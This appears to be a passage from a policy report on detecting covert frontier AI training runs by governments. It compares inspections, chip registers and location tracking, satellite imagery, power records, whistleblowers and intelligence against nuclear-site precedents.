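Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. An inspector allowed to read the code could probably recognise a large training run within days, though nobody has tested this. But the code is among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The report therefore suggests that inspectors read the code once, to confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record the site's power use and network traffic at the same time. After that, they would monitor only those measurements and ask to see the code again if the pattern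 changed.

If inspectors visited monthly, a 30-day run could fit almost entirely between two visits. Permanent inspectors would avoid these gaps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) points out that the US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control, Daley (2026) writes that finding a run after the model has been copied gives "information, not a warning". He calls for checks during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, but he warns that continuous checks could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing supply is. A government that fears this kind of spying may agree only to slower checks.

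### Tracking chips to undeclared sites

None of these methods works at a site the verifier doesn't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. A verifier could keep records of new chips from the factory to the data centre and check whether any fail to arrive.

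Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that it has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with legal powers could locate a much larger share.

The more often someone checks a chip register, the sooner they can notice missing chips. With a check every 90 days, chips that disappeared just after one would go unnoticed for almost three months, so a 54-day training run could finish before anyone began looking for them. The next check would show that the chips were missing but not where they had gone.

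Chips that report their own location would shorten this delay. Servers in several places would send each chip a signal and estimate its position from the time it took to respond. A chip that stopped responding could trigger an alarm within hours or days, but the search would only begin then. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify* estimated that this technology was two to four years away, mainly because the chips would need better protection against tampering.

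### Satellite images and power records

Satellites can photograph a suspicious site without the host country's permission, and cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans outside a building to estimate how much power it uses.

Large sites are also easier to find than small ones because of their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it gives off as much heat as a far larger building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket.

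Satellites are most useful during construction, which may give analysts months or years to notice a data centre before its first training run, because images can't show when training begins. Tests of satellite searches have measured whether a program can recognise a data centre, but nobody has measured how long a hidden one goes unrecognised after construction starts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellites as one part of a wider set of methods.

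Electricity records could help confirm a suspicion. A 10-megawatt site uses a large and nearly constant amount of power, but so do many factories and the 137 American cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. The local power company also holds the records, and a government hiding a cluster would be unlikely to let it share them.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People who know about a covert run can reveal it at any time, even if the site is too small to stand out from above. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but say it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper names 1,254.

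The likely delay before an insider reports a secret run depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose 300 people know and each has a 10% chance of reporting it in any given year. The verifier could expect 30 reports a year, and the first would come after 12 days on average. If only 30 carefully chosen people know and each has a 1% chance, the average wait is more than three years. These probabilities are invented, and real insiders influence one another, but the calculation shows why no single delay applies to all covert projects. A secret project could also involve fewer people by using AI systems to do much of the work.

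Rewards and protection could make people more willing to come forward. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

National intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit sources and follow payments. Baker and colleagues note that international inspectors at the IAEA have often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies. But Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

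A tip still has to lead to an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one, so a similar rule for AI might not guarantee a quick response.

### How long hidden nuclear sites went unnoticed

Secret nuclear facilities are the closest precedents for a hidden data centre. The dates below are approximate because governments still dispute when some of the work began.

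| Facility | Work began | Exposed | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme | 1982 | 1991 | about 9 years |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | 2000–2001 | August 2002 | 1–2 years |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | 2001 | spring 2007 | about 6 years |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006–2007 | September 2009 | 2–3 years |
| North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon | April 2009 | November 2010 | 19 months |

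Two of these programmes were partly or wholly at sites that outsiders already knew about. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Iraqi research centre where some of the enrichment work took place. Foreign governments had watched Yongbyon for years, but outsiders learned of the new plant there when North Korea showed it to a visiting American scientist. A declared data centre could likewise contain an undeclared cluster, so inspectors need access to the whole site.

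Intelligence agencies sometimes knew about secret nuclear sites before the public did. American officials said they had followed Fordow for years before revealing it. American and Israeli intelligence established in spring 2007 that a building in Syria was a reactor, and Israel bombed it that September, roughly half a year later. A response that slow would be too late for most training runs.

If finding a hidden cluster took two years on average, a verifier would have an 8% chance of finding it within the 60-day detection window of a 90-day run. In the earlier example, where the cluster existed for a year before a 29-day run, the chance would be 39%.

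Two years may be too pessimistic for a large data centre, which needs a lot of power and visible cooling, and is probably too optimistic for a cluster of 1,000 chips. The list also includes only facilities that someone eventually found. Nuclear researchers don't have a measured detection rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models how technologies for hiding weapons programmes compete with technologies for finding them, and it assumes a 50% chance of detection when the two are evenly matched.

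### Comparing the methods

The table assumes a seven-day response at known sites, where inspectors can quickly have the power cut, and a 30-day response at undeclared ones. At an undeclared site, a verifier can therefore stop a 30-day run only by finding the site before training starts. "Judged" means nobody has measured or simulated the delay, so it is estimated from how the method works.

| Site | Method | Likely detection delay | Basis | Fast enough for | Available now? |
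|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Power meter | 10 minutes to a day for most runs | simulated | 30, 90 and 180 days, if the chips train in step | meters exist, but the method is untested at a real data centre |
| Known | Chip logs | days to weeks, depending on inspections | calculated | 30, 90 and 180 days, with enough inspections | no, needs more secure chips or added processors |
| Known | Network taps | minutes to days | judged | 30, 90 and 180 days | no, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
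| Known | Permanent inspectors with access to code | days | judged | 30, 90 and 180 days | yes |
| Known | Monthly inspections | up to a month | judged | 90 and 180 days | yes |
| Undeclared | Chip register checked every 90 days | up to 90 days, then a search | judged | possibly 180 days | yes, but chips that report their location need development |
| Undeclared | Satellite images | months for large sites, perhaps never for small ones | judged | possibly 180 days | yes |
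| Undeclared | Intelligence | months to years | judged from nuclear cases | none reliably | yes |
| Undeclared | Whistleblowers | days to never | judged | 90 and 180 days, if many people know | yes |
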